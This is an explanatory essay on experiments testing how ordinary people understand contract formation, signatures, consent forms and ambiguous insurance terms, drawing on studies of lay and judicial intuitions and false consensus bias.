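# What experiments show about how ordinary people read and consent to contracts

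## How contract law decides meaning and consent, and how lay judgments are tested

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. To decide whether two people have made one, and what it obliges them to do, judges often ask how an ordinary or reasonable person would have understood the words. They usually answer from their own intuition. Since about 2008, psychologists and legal scholars have used surveys and experiments to put contract disputes to lay people (those without legal training). This work is part of experimental jurisprudence, which Tobia defines in *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2022) as scholarship that brings data, typically from experiments, to questions of legal theory.

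Suppose Dana wants to rejoin a gym where she was once a member for two years. The salesman tells her she can cancel at any time for free. She signs a four-page form without reading it. A clause on page three reads, "A fee of $300 applies to cancellation in the first year of membership." Three months later, Dana cancels and the gym sends her a bill.

Whether Dana owes $300 involves four separate questions. The first is whether there is a contract, and there almost certainly is, since she signed a form and used the gym. The second is what its words mean. "The first year of membership" could run from the day she signed this form or from the day she first joined, years earlier. The third is whether she consented to the fee, since she signed a document that contained it but the salesman had told her there was none. The fourth is whether she must pay.

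The answers to these questions can differ. Someone might think that the clause covers Dana, that she never really agreed to it, and that she has to pay anyway. Lawyers treat a contract's meaning and its legal effect as separate questions. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the relevant passage of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The passage gives the example of a promise to pay a penalty, which a court may fully understand and still refuse to enforce.

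### The rules a court would apply

Much of the research uses American participants, so American law is the natural baseline. Under the objective theory used by American courts, a contract means what a reasonable person would take the parties' words and acts to mean. Subjective intention, what a party actually had in mind, still matters. If both sides attached the same meaning to a word, that meaning governs. If they attached different meanings, a party is bound by the other's meaning only if they knew or had reason to know of it.

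*Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations* (Hoffman, 2025) describes contract interpretation as usually having two steps. The judge or jury first decides whether the clause can plausibly have more than one meaning. The parties can introduce further evidence, such as what they said while negotiating, only if the clause is ambiguous. Under the Restatement, judges consider context from the start. Courts in New York and Delaware, whose law governs a great many business contracts, are closer to textualism, which means deciding what a legal text means mainly from its wording. Hoffman finds it unclear which approach most states now follow. The approach could matter to Dana, because "the first year of membership" may seem clear to a judge who looks only at the page, and becomes doubtful once the judge knows that she was a member before.

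The parol evidence rule affects whether Dana can rely on the salesman's promise of free cancellation. Lawyers use "parol evidence", as *The Parol Evidence Rule* explains, for any evidence outside the written contract, whether or not it is oral. Once the parties have adopted a writing as the final statement of their terms, neither can use an earlier promise to contradict it. Murray insists in *The Parol Evidence Process and Standardized Agreements Under the Restatement (Second)* that the writing is still only evidence of the contract, so a court has to decide whether the parties meant it to be final. If they did, Dana cannot use the salesman's promise to strike out the fee, though she may still be able to use it to prove fraud.

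Two further rules favour her. Courts read unclear terms against the party that drafted them (contra proferentem), which here would mean counting her first year from when she originally joined. Under the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which the same institute published in 2024, courts should also read ambiguous standard terms to give effect to the consumer's reasonable expectations. That idea comes largely from insurance cases, including a famous one that Hoffman retells. A fertilizer company had a burglary policy that paid only if tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals had left visible marks at the point of entry. A burglar broke in and left tyre tracks in the mud but no tool marks, and the insurer refused to pay. The Iowa Supreme Court held that a buyer would not have expected such an exclusion in the definition of burglary. The judges reasoned about buyers' expectations without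 any data on them.

The duty to read counts against Dana. The phrase means that people who sign a form accept its terms whether or not they read them, not that anyone is made to read. Under the Restatement, courts treat everyone who signed the same standard form alike, "without regard to their knowledge or understanding of the standard terms". Fraud is the exception. Tobia gives the example of a seller who says a car has ten thousand miles on it when it has a hundred thousand. On the standard legal view, the buyer's "yes" is not valid consent because the lie was material, meaning that it concerned something that mattered to the decision. Neither rule clearly fits Dana's case, because the truth was on page three but the salesman's lie may be the reason she did not look for it. States differ over how far a customer may rely on a spoken promise that the signed page contradicts.

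### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, people judge a short story whose details vary at random between groups. To test how the salesman's lie affects people's judgment, a researcher would write two versions of Dana's story, one in which he says that leaving costs nothing and one in which he doesn't mention leaving. The rest of the story and the question at the end would be identical. A computer assigns each participant to one version at random, and participants answer on a scale, such as from 1 (Dana certainly does not have to pay) to 7 (she certainly does). With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics and past trouble with gyms. So if their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the salesman's words caused the difference.

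A study from outside contract law shows that results can depend on whether participants see one version of a story or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń about a strawberry farmer who, after two years without a flood, leaves the flood barriers down and spends the money on her workers' kitchens. One group read that the river stayed low. Another read that a freak storm flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and two children. Asked how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view", the two groups gave quite different answers, even though the farmer's decision and what she knew were identical in both stories. When the researchers showed new participants both endings side by side, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the gap between the separate groups was an error that people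 avoid when they can compare. That seems partly right, but participants who see both stories also see exactly what the experimenter changed, and people like to look consistent. A contract study that only compares separate groups leaves open whether its participants would disown the effect if they saw both versions.

A difference in means is also easy to over-read. Imagine that the group who read about the lie average 4.5 and the other group 5.5. The lie lowered the ratings, yet both averages are above the midpoint, so most people in both groups may think that Dana has to pay. And an average of 4 can come from a roomful of people who cannot decide or from two camps at 1 and 7. With a very large sample, even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test. Percentages help, if one looks at what went into them. Tobia describes a survey on whether a person who keeps a gun in a locked glove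 compartment "carries a firearm". It used a six-point scale, which has no midpoint, and 73% came down on the side of yes, but that figure includes everyone who agreed only "somewhat". All the participants read the same story, too, so the survey measured opinion without showing what moves it. (Some scholars would have courts settle disputed contract terms with surveys of much this kind.)

Researchers sometimes give the same stories to people with legal training. In one experiment, professional judges read about a mayor who builds a highway knowing that it will harm wildlife. Much as lay people do, they rated the harm as more intentional when the animals died than when the work merely disturbed them. Legal training therefore does not remove every lay habit, but Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, report that in most experiments lay people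 behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. Lay results are therefore poor predictions of rulings, and Tobia does not offer them as such. Studies that try to model juries give participants a detailed case and the instructions a real jury would hear, whereas the typical vignette is a paragraph long and the participants never deliberate.

Experiments on lay judgments may also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. When a large team repeated psychology experiments published in 2008, only a third to a half gave the original result. A similar project repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, whose methods are closer to those used to test lay judgments about law, and got the original result about 70% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet produced such a figure for experimental jurisprudence. Many participants come from online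 platforms, and the quality of answers from one of the most popular, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, has fallen sharply. Many researchers now commit to their analysis in advance and publish their data, which should make results more reliable.

### What a respondent may be reporting

Participants can interpret the question "Does Dana have to pay?" in three ways. One may take it as a question about what the law is and predict what a court would do, which they can get wrong. Another may say what the law should be, an opinion that no statute can refute. A third may imagine being Dana and report what they would do, which might be to pay because $300 is not worth a fight. The same person can think that a court would side with the gym, that it shouldn't, and that they would pay. Many vignettes do not mention law. They ask whether someone "agreed" or "consented" and leave participants to decide what kind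 of question that is.

Small changes of wording can produce answers that seem to contradict each other. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donelson and Hannikainen asked people about the law of an imaginary society. More people agreed that the law as enforced "could not" differ much from the law as officials announced it than agreed that it "does not" differ much. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since whatever could not happen does not happen. Perhaps people took "could not" to be about an ideal of law and "does not" to be about law in practice.

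People's answers about contracts can also differ between general and particular cases. Hoffman reports from joint work with Wilkinson-Ryan and Campbell that people will sometimes agree in the abstract that breaking a contract can be good, but disapprove of a particular breach. Hoffman also warns against treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. People's belief that fine print binds them is weak evidence of how they would read an unclear clause in it. And consumers might want other customers held to every term of a bad deal while wanting to get out of their own. These cautions matter for the experiments on fine-print fraud, in which a seller's spoken promise contradicts the signed form, as with Dana.

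### Whether lay answers should count

Jiménez (2021), in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*, argues that courts and legal theorists should not care what lay people think about the content of legal concepts. Jiménez grants that law depends on how people conceive of it, but holds that the relevant people are legal officials, because they do the artificial and technical reasoning that a legal system runs on. What "consent" means in law therefore depends on how officials use the word. Citizens may then live under rules they do not recognise, and one may well want the law to be more responsive to them, but wanting this does not change what the law is.

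Tobia gives several answers to the objection that only officials' concepts count. Lay people sit on juries and sign contracts, so they apply legal concepts and live under them. Law is supposed to give fair notice, which is hard when words mean one thing to officials and another to everyone else. Tobia also makes a democratic argument that ordinary concepts give citizens some input into the law. Finally, legal philosophers have long tested their theories against their own intuitions about imaginary cases, and most of them are not officials either, so the objection would also rule out decades of traditional legal philosophy. If those philosophers were speaking for "us all", it seems fair to ask other people too. This last reply is strong against traditional philosophers but weaker against Jiménez, who could accept the consequence and criticises armchair appeals to folk concepts in the same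 essay.

The two sides are now closer than their papers' titles suggest. By 2025, in *The Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence*, Jiménez gave experiments an important but partial role, alongside anthropology and other ways of studying legal practice. Few experimenters think the law should simply copy lay opinion, and Sommers, who ran the best-known experiments on consent, argues that it should not.

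In contract law, the objection has force against some rules and very little against others. Surveying people about the parol evidence rule would be pointless, as Tobia agrees, because the rule has no counterpart in ordinary thought. But under the objective theory, which is also a rule made by officials, they must consider how a reasonable person would understand the words. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts goes further and directs courts to the "ordinary behavior and perspective of consumers". So even if only officials' concepts count, some of those concepts make lay understanding relevant.

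The meaning of "reasonable" remains unsettled. If it means roughly "average", a survey could in principle measure it. Hoffman raises the possibility that courts should instead ask how consumers ought to have understood a deal, whether or not they did, since many consumers seem willing to hold themselves to terms that contract scholars think nobody should have to accept. Lay people do not equate "reasonable" with "average" either. In experiments by Tobia, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants judged questions such as how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering. A blend of what they thought average and what they thought ideal predicted their answers better than either did alone.

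## What people think makes an agreement binding

In 1907 a Missouri court had to decide whether an employee named Embry had a contract for the following year. When he asked his boss about it, his boss said, "Go ahead, you're all right", but later denied having meant to promise anything. The court found a contract because a reasonable person would have taken those words as a yes, and Embry did. Law students learn from cases like this that most contracts don't have to be in writing. One side makes an offer, the other accepts, and the contract generally exists once the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. A rule called the statute of frauds requires a signed writing for some deals, such as the sale of an expensive boat.

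In *Intuitive Formalism in Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2015) suspects that many people without legal training would be startled to learn that an unwritten agreement can be a binding contract. Experiments largely support this. But people also feel obliged by deals they do not regard as contracts, which makes it harder to say what a signature adds.

### When people think a contract begins

In *The Common Sense of Contract Formation* (2015), Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman gave 100 people on Mechanical Turk four short stories, each a sequence of events. Participants had to pick the first event at which an American court would find an enforceable contract. They earned a dollar, plus 25 cents for each right answer.

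In one story, Pam writes on Facebook that she hopes to get $2,000 for her old Toyota. Doug emails, "I'll buy it!", and offers to bring a cheque the next day. Pam emails back to say yes, and the next day Doug pays and takes the car. In law the contract exists from Pam's reply, and participants were told in the story that emails can form a contract. By Wilkinson-Ryan's account, only 24% chose that reply as the moment the contract was formed. Another 18% chose Doug's email, which would be right if Pam's post counted as an offer, and 51% chose the payment. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman interpret the survey as showing "an almost rigid refusal to acknowledge verbal agreements". That seems too strong for this story, since about four in ten chose one of the two emails, both sent before any money changed hands.

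Many participants also gave too much weight to signatures. In one scenario, a builder left them the paperwork for an $11,000 extension and asked them to phone his office to accept. That evening they told a friend they had decided to accept, then signed the paperwork alone, and the next morning they phoned the builder. Most said the agreement became binding when they signed, though nobody else had seen the signature and the builder had asked for a phone call. A third correctly chose the phone call. Very few chose the conversation with the friend, so participants were not just choosing the moment they decided.

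In a story about Janine, who signs a builder's form at home and posts it the next day, more than half also said the agreement became binding when she signed. Legally, it becomes binding when she posts the form, under an old exception called the mailbox rule. Only slightly more people chose that moment than chose the moment she took the form home to think.

In the remaining story, Peter orders custom speakers by phone, agrees to a specification and a price, and pays by card. Eight days later the speakers arrive with a sheet of terms, which require him to take any dispute to arbitration and give him 14 days to return the speakers if he objects. Courts and scholars disagree about when such a contract is complete, so the researchers paid everyone the bonus regardless of their answer. By a clear margin, the most common answer was that the contract was complete when Peter paid. Someone who thinks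 this way believes the deal was done before the terms arrived, and so has less reason to read them.

The sample of a hundred online workers was small and unrepresentative, although an earlier run with participants from another firm, and without bonuses, gave similar answers. The survey also does not show why people chose as they did. One sensible reason would be concern about proof, because a person who expects to lose in court without a document may well say that there is no enforceable contract until there is a document. Wilkinson-Ryan responds that emails can also be used as evidence in court, yet most participants did not choose them.

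### The contract schema

A schema is a mental picture of a typical thing or situation, which people use to fill in what they have not observed. Someone handed a menu by a waiter expects a bill at the end, even in an unfamiliar restaurant. Sommers (2021) argues in *Contract Schemas*, a review of earlier research, that people picture a typical contract as a written document full of impenetrable text and hidden conditions, which people routinely sign without understanding it. Nancy Kim, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, adds that people associate contracts with small type, long sentences, jargon and loopholes. Focus group members most often mentioned signing, which came up nearly twice as often as any other feature.

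The schema could affect someone who never reads the document. Suppose that a person receives a page of dense type with legal vocabulary and a line for a signature. Because the page matches their picture of a contract, they treat it as one, whatever its terms are. According to Sommers, they then assume that the terms will be enforced as written, and they feel that they have to perform and that they have given up rights.

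A document that looks like a contract could therefore make people feel committed even if it had little or no legal force. People could also fail to recognize a binding agreement as a contract when it comes in another form, such as Pam and Doug's emails.

Wilkinson-Ryan argues that people get this picture from their own contracts. Most of the contracts that Americans knowingly enter are with companies such as Amazon, AT&T and Visa, and these come with standard terms and a record that the customer agreed. The amount of paperwork has little to do with the amount of money at stake. A song bought on iTunes comes with terms for every contingency, while a homeowner who trusts her builder might sensibly prefer a spoken deal for a $20,000 renovation. So companies write most of the formal contracts that people see, and a person who generalised from them would conclude that contract law is about forms.

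This account is plausible, but the survey answers alone do not establish it. People might have picked up the same idea from films that show people signing contracts. If experience shapes the schema, people who have made different kinds of contracts should recognise different things as contracts. Hoffman later tested this prediction.

### Whether a contract makes people stay

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman tested whether believing they have a contract changes what people do, even when they can leave for free. They asked 296 people to imagine buying car insurance from a local agent for $77 a month. The cover started immediately, and everyone could cancel for free within three days. One group read that the contract was already in force but that they could cancel it. The other read that the contract would take effect only after the three days. In the scenario, a rival insurer then advertised a discount.

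People who thought they were under contract were less inclined to shop around. On a seven-point scale, their average likelihood of phoning the rival was 4.2, against 5.1 in the other group, and their likelihood of switching to save $7 a month was 3.9, against 4.5. They also wanted a bigger saving before they would switch, about $13 a month compared with $10, but this result is less reliable. One participant in ten, presumably misunderstanding the question, said they would switch to a rival that charged more than $77, and the difference appears only when the researchers drop or adjust those answers.

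Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with law students and a car lease. They conclude that merely having a contract changes how people behave. However, in the insurance stories, people in the contract group "sign and drive home", while those in the other group "agree and drive home". Some of the effect may therefore come from the signature rather than the belief that a contract exists.

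Wilkinson-Ryan's own experiment tested the effect of a signature more directly. Participants imagined that they had advertised a motor boat for $12,500 and accepted an offer of $12,000. In one version the two sides signed an agreement of sale, and in the other they only agreed aloud. In both, the law let either side withdraw without penalty during a three-day waiting period. A passer-by then offered the full $12,500. In the signed version, 30.3% of participants would cancel the first deal, compared with 44.0% in the spoken version. The median price at which people would drop the first buyer was $13,500 with a signature and $13,000 without one.

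Signing made people moderately more likely to keep the deal, but the evidence for this is not very strong. If signing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large in the cancellation figures nearly one time in twenty. Most people in both groups would have kept the deal and turned down $500. Signing also made little difference to how wrong people thought it was to cancel, which the two groups rated at 4.1 and 3.9 out of seven.

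Wilkinson-Ryan suggests two possible reasons why a signature matters. It may tell the other party that they can count on the deal, so that backing out would disappoint them more. Or people may see signing itself as something close to a sacred act. The ratings of wrongness don't fit either explanation well, since under both we would expect people to judge backing out after signing more harshly.

Some laws give buyers a cooling-off period, a few days in which they can cancel a purchase. These periods do not help much if signing makes buyers stop looking for a better deal. A company could get the signature early and offer free cancellation, expecting few customers to use it.

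### Phone calls, web pages and screens

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman doubted that clicking "I agree" would feel like signing. Hoffman (2016) studied the question in *From Promise to Form*, using a sample of 1,008 American adults aged 18 to 90 that roughly matched the population by age. Participants read about Sally, who buys a phone. In one version she orders it on a web page and does not open the linked terms. In the other she orders it by telephone and declines the salesman's offer to tell her the terms. The phone arrives while she is on holiday, she dislikes the colour, and she returns it after the ten-day limit. The company bills her $20.

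Of those who read about the web page, 30% thought that the limit bound Sally as soon as she agreed, compared with 20% of those who read about the telephone order. Similarly, 6% denied that the online order was a binding contract, compared with 14% for the telephone order. Sally signed nothing in either version, so people seem to treat a written page with a button to press as more binding than a conversation. But they found it equally acceptable for her to return the phone in both cases, much as the boat-sellers' ratings of wrongness hardly changed.

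The difference was larger among people aged 35 and under, of whom 3% denied that the online contract was binding and 16% denied that the telephone contract was. Among older people the figures were 7% and 12%. Hoffman also estimated how the younger group's answers varied with their shopping habits. About 10% of those who never bought online doubted the telephone contract, rising to 21% of those who bought online very often, while doubts about the online contract stayed between 2% and 4%. This is consistent with people learning from experience what a contract looks like. As Hoffman acknowledges, though, it is a correlation, and frequent online shoppers may differ from others in many other ways.

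Whether the writing is on paper or on a screen seems to matter much less. Hoffman's participants also read about Kevin, who signs a pharmacy's form to have his medicine posted to him and overlooks a box that would have stopped the pharmacy from passing his details to marketing companies. Some read that he signed on paper, others on a tablet. This made no detectable difference to whether people thought he had agreed to the sharing. In the sample as a whole, people judged the sharing slightly fairer after a paper signature, but the difference could easily be chance. It came from older people, 48% of whom called the sharing unfair after a paper signature and 55% after a digital one. In the younger group, the figure was 49% in both cases.

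The word "contract" can also put people off. Hoffman offered participants a gym membership at $50 a month for a year, or $60 a month with the freedom to leave. The $60 option was chosen by 62% of participants when the advertisement said "cancel at any time" and by 70% when it said "no contract", although the deal was the same and members had to sign terms and conditions either way. Only people over 35 responded to the label. Hoffman interprets this to mean that older people hear "contract" as a moral commitment with no way out and will pay to avoid one, whereas younger people think of contracts as the formal rules of a game.

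### Consent forms that resemble contracts

Hospitals and universities use consent forms to protect people. A patient who signs one gives permission for an operation and can still change her mind on the morning of the operation, and a volunteer can leave an experiment halfway through. But the form has the dense text and signature line of a contract, which is meant to hold people to what they agreed. Signers may therefore think of it as a contract and feel that it is too late to say no.

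Sommers and Bohns (2026) report three experiments in *Forms of Commitment*. In the laboratory, they asked people, either in writing or aloud, to consent to an unrestricted search of their smartphones. Those who were asked in writing reported feeling more pressure to consent than those who were asked aloud.

Reported pressure is a useful measure here because refusals may be too rare to compare. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns made a similar request, and 100 of 103 people promptly unlocked their phones and handed them over. Other participants only imagined the request, and most of them thought a reasonable person would refuse. People can evidently misjudge how free they would feel in a situation they have not been in. The participants who said what they would do about an imaginary boat or insurance policy may also have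 misjudged this.

Sommers and Bohns also asked about consent in a variety of settings, and participants regarded written consent as more binding than spoken consent. That is a natural view of contracts, but it is mistaken for medical and research consent forms, and a person who believes that their signature binds them may go through with something they no longer want.

In the remaining experiment, introducing written consent led people to give spoken consent less weight. A form can therefore make a spoken yes look like a preliminary step that does not count until somebody signs. This may partly explain why people gave the phone call to the builder so much less weight than the signature, since paperwork was already involved. It cannot be the whole reason, because most people discounted Pam and Doug's emails even though there was no paperwork.

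### Promises without paperwork

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman found that many people would keep to an unsigned deal even when a better one came along, which suggests that they do not think only signed documents matter. Just under 300 people imagined shopping for a used Mazda that a dealer had listed at $15,500. Each read about one stage of the purchase and then learned that another dealer had nearly the same car for $14,750. Even after signing, buyers had three days to return the car for a full refund.

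| How far the purchase had gone | Would or might buy from the other dealer | How wrong it would be (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer had left a voicemail asking about the car | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| The buyer had offered $15,000 by email | 80.8% | 2.0 |
| The dealer had accepted by phone | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| The buyer had also signed and paid | 42.8% | 2.9 |

Willingness to leave the deal fell by 20 percentage points when the dealer said yes on the phone, and by about as much again, 18 points, when the buyer signed and paid. Yet most people in the Pam and Doug survey, who came from the same pool of online workers, had thought that an exchange of emails made no contract.

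The percentages overstate how readily people would leave, because they include everyone who answered "not sure". Inconvenience may also explain some of the final drop, since a buyer who has paid has to ask for a refund. Even when the buyer had signed and paid, the average rating of how wrong it was to cancel was well below the middle of the scale.

In another experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, participants were more reluctant to let down a seller who had gone to trouble for them, even though they had promised him nothing firm. The 101 participants imagined phoning a man who was selling a 1998 Toyota, telling him they would pay his price of $2,300 if the car was clean and drove well, and arranging to see it the following weekend. In one version, he then took down the "For Sale" sign and had the car professionally cleaned for them. In the other, he had already had it cleaned before he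 advertised. When a similar car turned up elsewhere for $2,000, 70.0% would abandon the seller who had the car cleaned for them and 84.3% would abandon the other, a difference that could be chance. The median saving they wanted before they would cancel differed more clearly, at $200 for the seller who had the car cleaned for them and $100 for the other.

These answers fit a lot of older evidence that Wilkinson-Ryan collects. In games played for money, groups cooperated substantially more when everyone had promised to. The sociologist Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers for a 1963 article and heard that people who wanted to stay in business relied on a handshake and decent behavior rather than quoting contract clauses at each other.

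Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman tentatively conclude that people think legal obligation depends on formalities, chiefly a signature, but that moral obligation can start earlier and grow as the two sides get more involved. This explains how someone can say that Pam and Doug had no contract yet and still think Pam should not sell the car to somebody else that evening. It also means that people's answers about when a contract begins are a poor guide to when they will feel free to back out.

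### When formal words made no difference

Most of these experiments suggest that formality makes people more committed, at least a little. Lawyers have long assumed this. In 1941 the legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that formalities such as wax seals and notaries caution people and so make them take their promises more seriously. He thought a recital of consideration could do the same. This is a sentence stating that the person making a promise has received something in exchange for it, which lawyers call consideration. Courts usually will not enforce a promise given for nothing, but in many American states the recital alone can be enough to make a promise enforceable.

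Hoffman and Eigen (2017), in *Contract Consideration and Behavior*, tested Fuller's idea with real money. Temple Law's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment* describes an early version of the work, in which about 2,000 people online were paid to divide a sum between two other people. Later they could back out and take some of that money for themselves. One group had agreed to wording that recited consideration. A second had the recital and also received an extra payment of between 25 cents and a dollar. A third acknowledged that they were not forming a contract, and a control group saw no mention of contracts.

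The formal recital had no significant effect on whether people kept their word, compared with the control group. People who received the small payment kept their word more often, as Fuller would have predicted, since he thought token consideration worked only if someone actually handed it over. Surprisingly, people who had acknowledged that there was no contract were also less likely to back out, and they kept their word more often than those who had agreed to the recital. Both the recital's lack of effect and the disclaimer's benefit need explaining.

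The recital's failure is easier to explain than the payment's effect. To lawyers, a sentence about consideration is a formality, but ordinary people think of a contract as something they sign and pay for. Wilkinson-Ryan mentions anecdotal evidence that the consideration requirement sometimes surprises people. Anyone would recognise the small payment, though. It may have worked because paying feels like closing a deal, or because people like to return a favour, as they did with the man who cleaned his car. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

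The disclaimer result is harder to reconcile with the insurance experiment, in which people who read that they were not under contract became more willing to leave. The insurance customers may have understood "not under contract" to mean that they had not yet committed themselves and could go on shopping. The people dividing the money had already made their commitment, and they learned from the disclaimer only that the law would not enforce it. They may then have seen keeping it as a question of honour.

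Some other findings support that reading. In earlier work by Eigen, which Hoffman cites, people were less likely to keep an agreement when the researchers put the matter in legal rather than moral terms. In another study, Wilkinson-Ryan found that people were more willing to break a contract if it set the damages for breach in advance, apparently because the clause made them feel less guilty. Legal language can make a promise look like a choice between keeping it and paying to break it. A signature might not have this effect, since signing is the person's own act and puts no price on breaking the promise.

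Simpler explanations are also possible. Having to acknowledge an unusual statement may have made people think about what they were agreeing to. The boat buyer in Wilkinson-Ryan's story had made a deal and was waiting for his boat, whereas the people who stood to lose money in Hoffman and Eigen's experiment were third parties. The boat sellers also only said what they would do, while Hoffman and Eigen's participants could actually take the money.

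In every experimental group, most participants kept to the division they had first made, although they were anonymous, faced no legal penalty and would have gained by backing out. Among those aged 18 to 24, 54% backed out, compared with 22% of those aged 55 to 64. This is consistent with Hoffman's suggestion that younger people treat contracts more like the rules of a game, but they may simply have needed the money more. Testing the effect of formality itself would require an experiment with real money that varies the signature, the legal wording and the disclaimer separately.

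## How far people agree on what contract words mean

The objective theory asks how a reasonable person would understand a contract's words. This works best if reasonable people understand them in much the same way, but sometimes they don't. In a famous English case of 1864, two merchants had agreed on the sale of cotton to be shipped from Bombay to Liverpool on the Peerless. Two ships of that name made the voyage, one sailing in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell before the second ship arrived, and the buyer refused its cargo. The court held that there was no contract, because the two sides had different ships in mind.

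The merchants' misunderstanding was easy to see once somebody mentioned the second ship. A disagreement is harder to see when both sides know all the facts but differ on whether the wording covers them, as Dana and her gym might over "the first year of membership".

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, argue that judges take a risk when they rely on their own sense of English to settle disputes over what a contract means. People tend to overestimate how many others share their reading, an error called false consensus bias. A judge who wrongly thinks a clause is clear may refuse to hear evidence of what the parties said to each other, and will see no reason to read the clause against the company that drafted it.

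### Where agreement breaks down

People agree that a table is furniture but differ about lamps, and they also agree on some uses of more important words, such as "lie", and differ on others. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave 67 people short stories and asked whether someone in them had lied. In one story, Moe eats Juliet's cake and tells her that he didn't. All 67 said that he lied. In another, a sports fan phones his boss to say he is sick because he wants to skip work for a championship game. His slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning, so what he said was true. In this case, 57% said that he lied, 31% said that he didn't and 12% could not decide. The average rating was close to the middle of the scale, although most people had a definite opinion.

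A typical lie is a false statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. Moe's answer has all three features, so it is a lie whichever of them a person thinks essential. The fan's excuse isn't false, and people disagree about whether a lie has to be. They may never have noticed this disagreement before, because ordinary lies have all three features.

A contract term can be clear in typical cases and unclear in others. An insurance policy's exclusion for "pollution" plainly applies to a factory that leaks toxic sludge into the drinking water, but American courts have disagreed about whether it applies to floor sealant fumes that never leave the building. One federal court in Kansas found that the exclusion unambiguously covered scraps of metal in cattle feed, because the policy defined pollution to include any solid contaminant. The people who wrote the clause were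 presumably thinking of typical cases, which seldom end up in court.

### Sandblasters and a ski lodge

Solan and colleagues built two stories from disputes of this kind. In the first, Derek works for a company that sells sand for sandblasting. He inhales bacteria from sand that hangs in the air after tests, catches a serious lung disease, sues the company and wins. In the second, a ski resort uses dynamite to level the ground for a new lodge, and the blast damages the Walshes' house a quarter of a mile away. The Walshes also sue and win. In each story, the loser claims on its insurance. The researchers asked whether "pollution" had caused Derek's illness and whether "earth movement" had damaged the Walshes' house. Participants could answer yes, no or can't decide. They then guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer, and said how confident they were.

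The lay participants were 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park, who each read one story in return for a two-dollar donation to charity. For half of them, the policy excluded pollution or earth movement, so answering yes meant the insurer would not have to pay. For the other half, the policy specifically covered it, so yes meant the insurer would. This difference hardly changed the answers. Thirty people read each version of Derek's story, and 13 said yes when that helped the insurer, compared with 14 when it hurt the insurer. The disagreement therefore seems to have been about the words rather than about whether insurers deserve to lose.

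The researchers also gave the stories, in the exclusion version only, to 64 state and federal judges at a conference.

| Who answered, and about what | Answer | Share who gave it | Their average guess at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| | Can't decide | 13.3% | 38.4% |
| Lay people, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
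| | Can't decide | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| | Can't decide | 27.3% | 77.2% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| | Can't decide | 6.5% | 79.0% |

Lay people split almost evenly on both questions, but those who said yes and those who said no both thought they were in a clear majority. On average, people overestimated the share who agreed with them by 19.4 percentage points on the pollution question and 23.5 on the earth movement question. Most were moderately or very confident that they were right.

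The judges agreed with each other more than the lay people did, and most of them would have made the insurer pay. They still overestimated how many other judges shared their answer, by 25.9 percentage points for pollution and 15.0 for earth movement. Most of that error came from judges who were not in the majority. The 22 judges who found no earth movement estimated their colleagues' agreement almost exactly, while the seven who did find it thought 71% of judges would agree with them, when 23% did. The judges also overestimated agreement when asked about lay people, by 16.9 and 21.8 points respectively. Some of these groups are tiny, with only four judges saying Derek's illness came from pollution, so the separate rows for judges are less reliable than the overall pattern.

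### A larger test

Two words and four small groups are little evidence about contracts in general. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment of the same kind with 1,380 people recruited online. They took 25 terms from the consumer materials of an international insurer and wrote 46 sets of stories around them. Each set had three versions: one in which the researchers expected most people to say the policy covered the claim, one in which they expected most to say it didn't, and a controversial one. Each participant read one version from each of three sets.

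One group of cases concerned Tom, who lives near a large lake and whose home insurance covers "Wind Damage", defined as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the clear case for coverage, a wind stronger than 55 mph damages his roof. In the clear case against, Tom is working on the roof while the wind is blowing, and his ringing phone startles him into dropping a heavy toolbox on it. In the controversial case, the wind drives waves into the house and the waves damage the roof. The insurance covers this damage only if damage "from" wind includes damage that the wind causes indirectly, through the water.

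The researchers measured each person's error by subtracting the actual level of agreement from the person's guess. If 55% of people think the policy covers the waves, 35% think it doesn't and 10% can't decide, then someone who says yes and guesses that 70 people in 100 would agree has an error of +15. Someone who says no and guesses 60 has an error of +25, and someone who can't decide and guesses 40 has an error of +30. If everyone in each group guessed the same way, the average error would be 20 points. The actual average across all the controversial stories was 15.32 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with so many answers.

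Even in the supposedly clear stories, people who had given the less popular answer overestimated how many others agreed with them. These stories were also less clear than the researchers had expected. When the researchers thought the policy plainly covered the claim, 89% of answers agreed with them, but when they thought it plainly did not, only 72% did. Waldon and colleagues concede that they had shown some false consensus bias themselves. Alternatively, people may have given policyholders the benefit of the doubt, but that would conflict with the park experiment, where it made no difference whom a yes would help.

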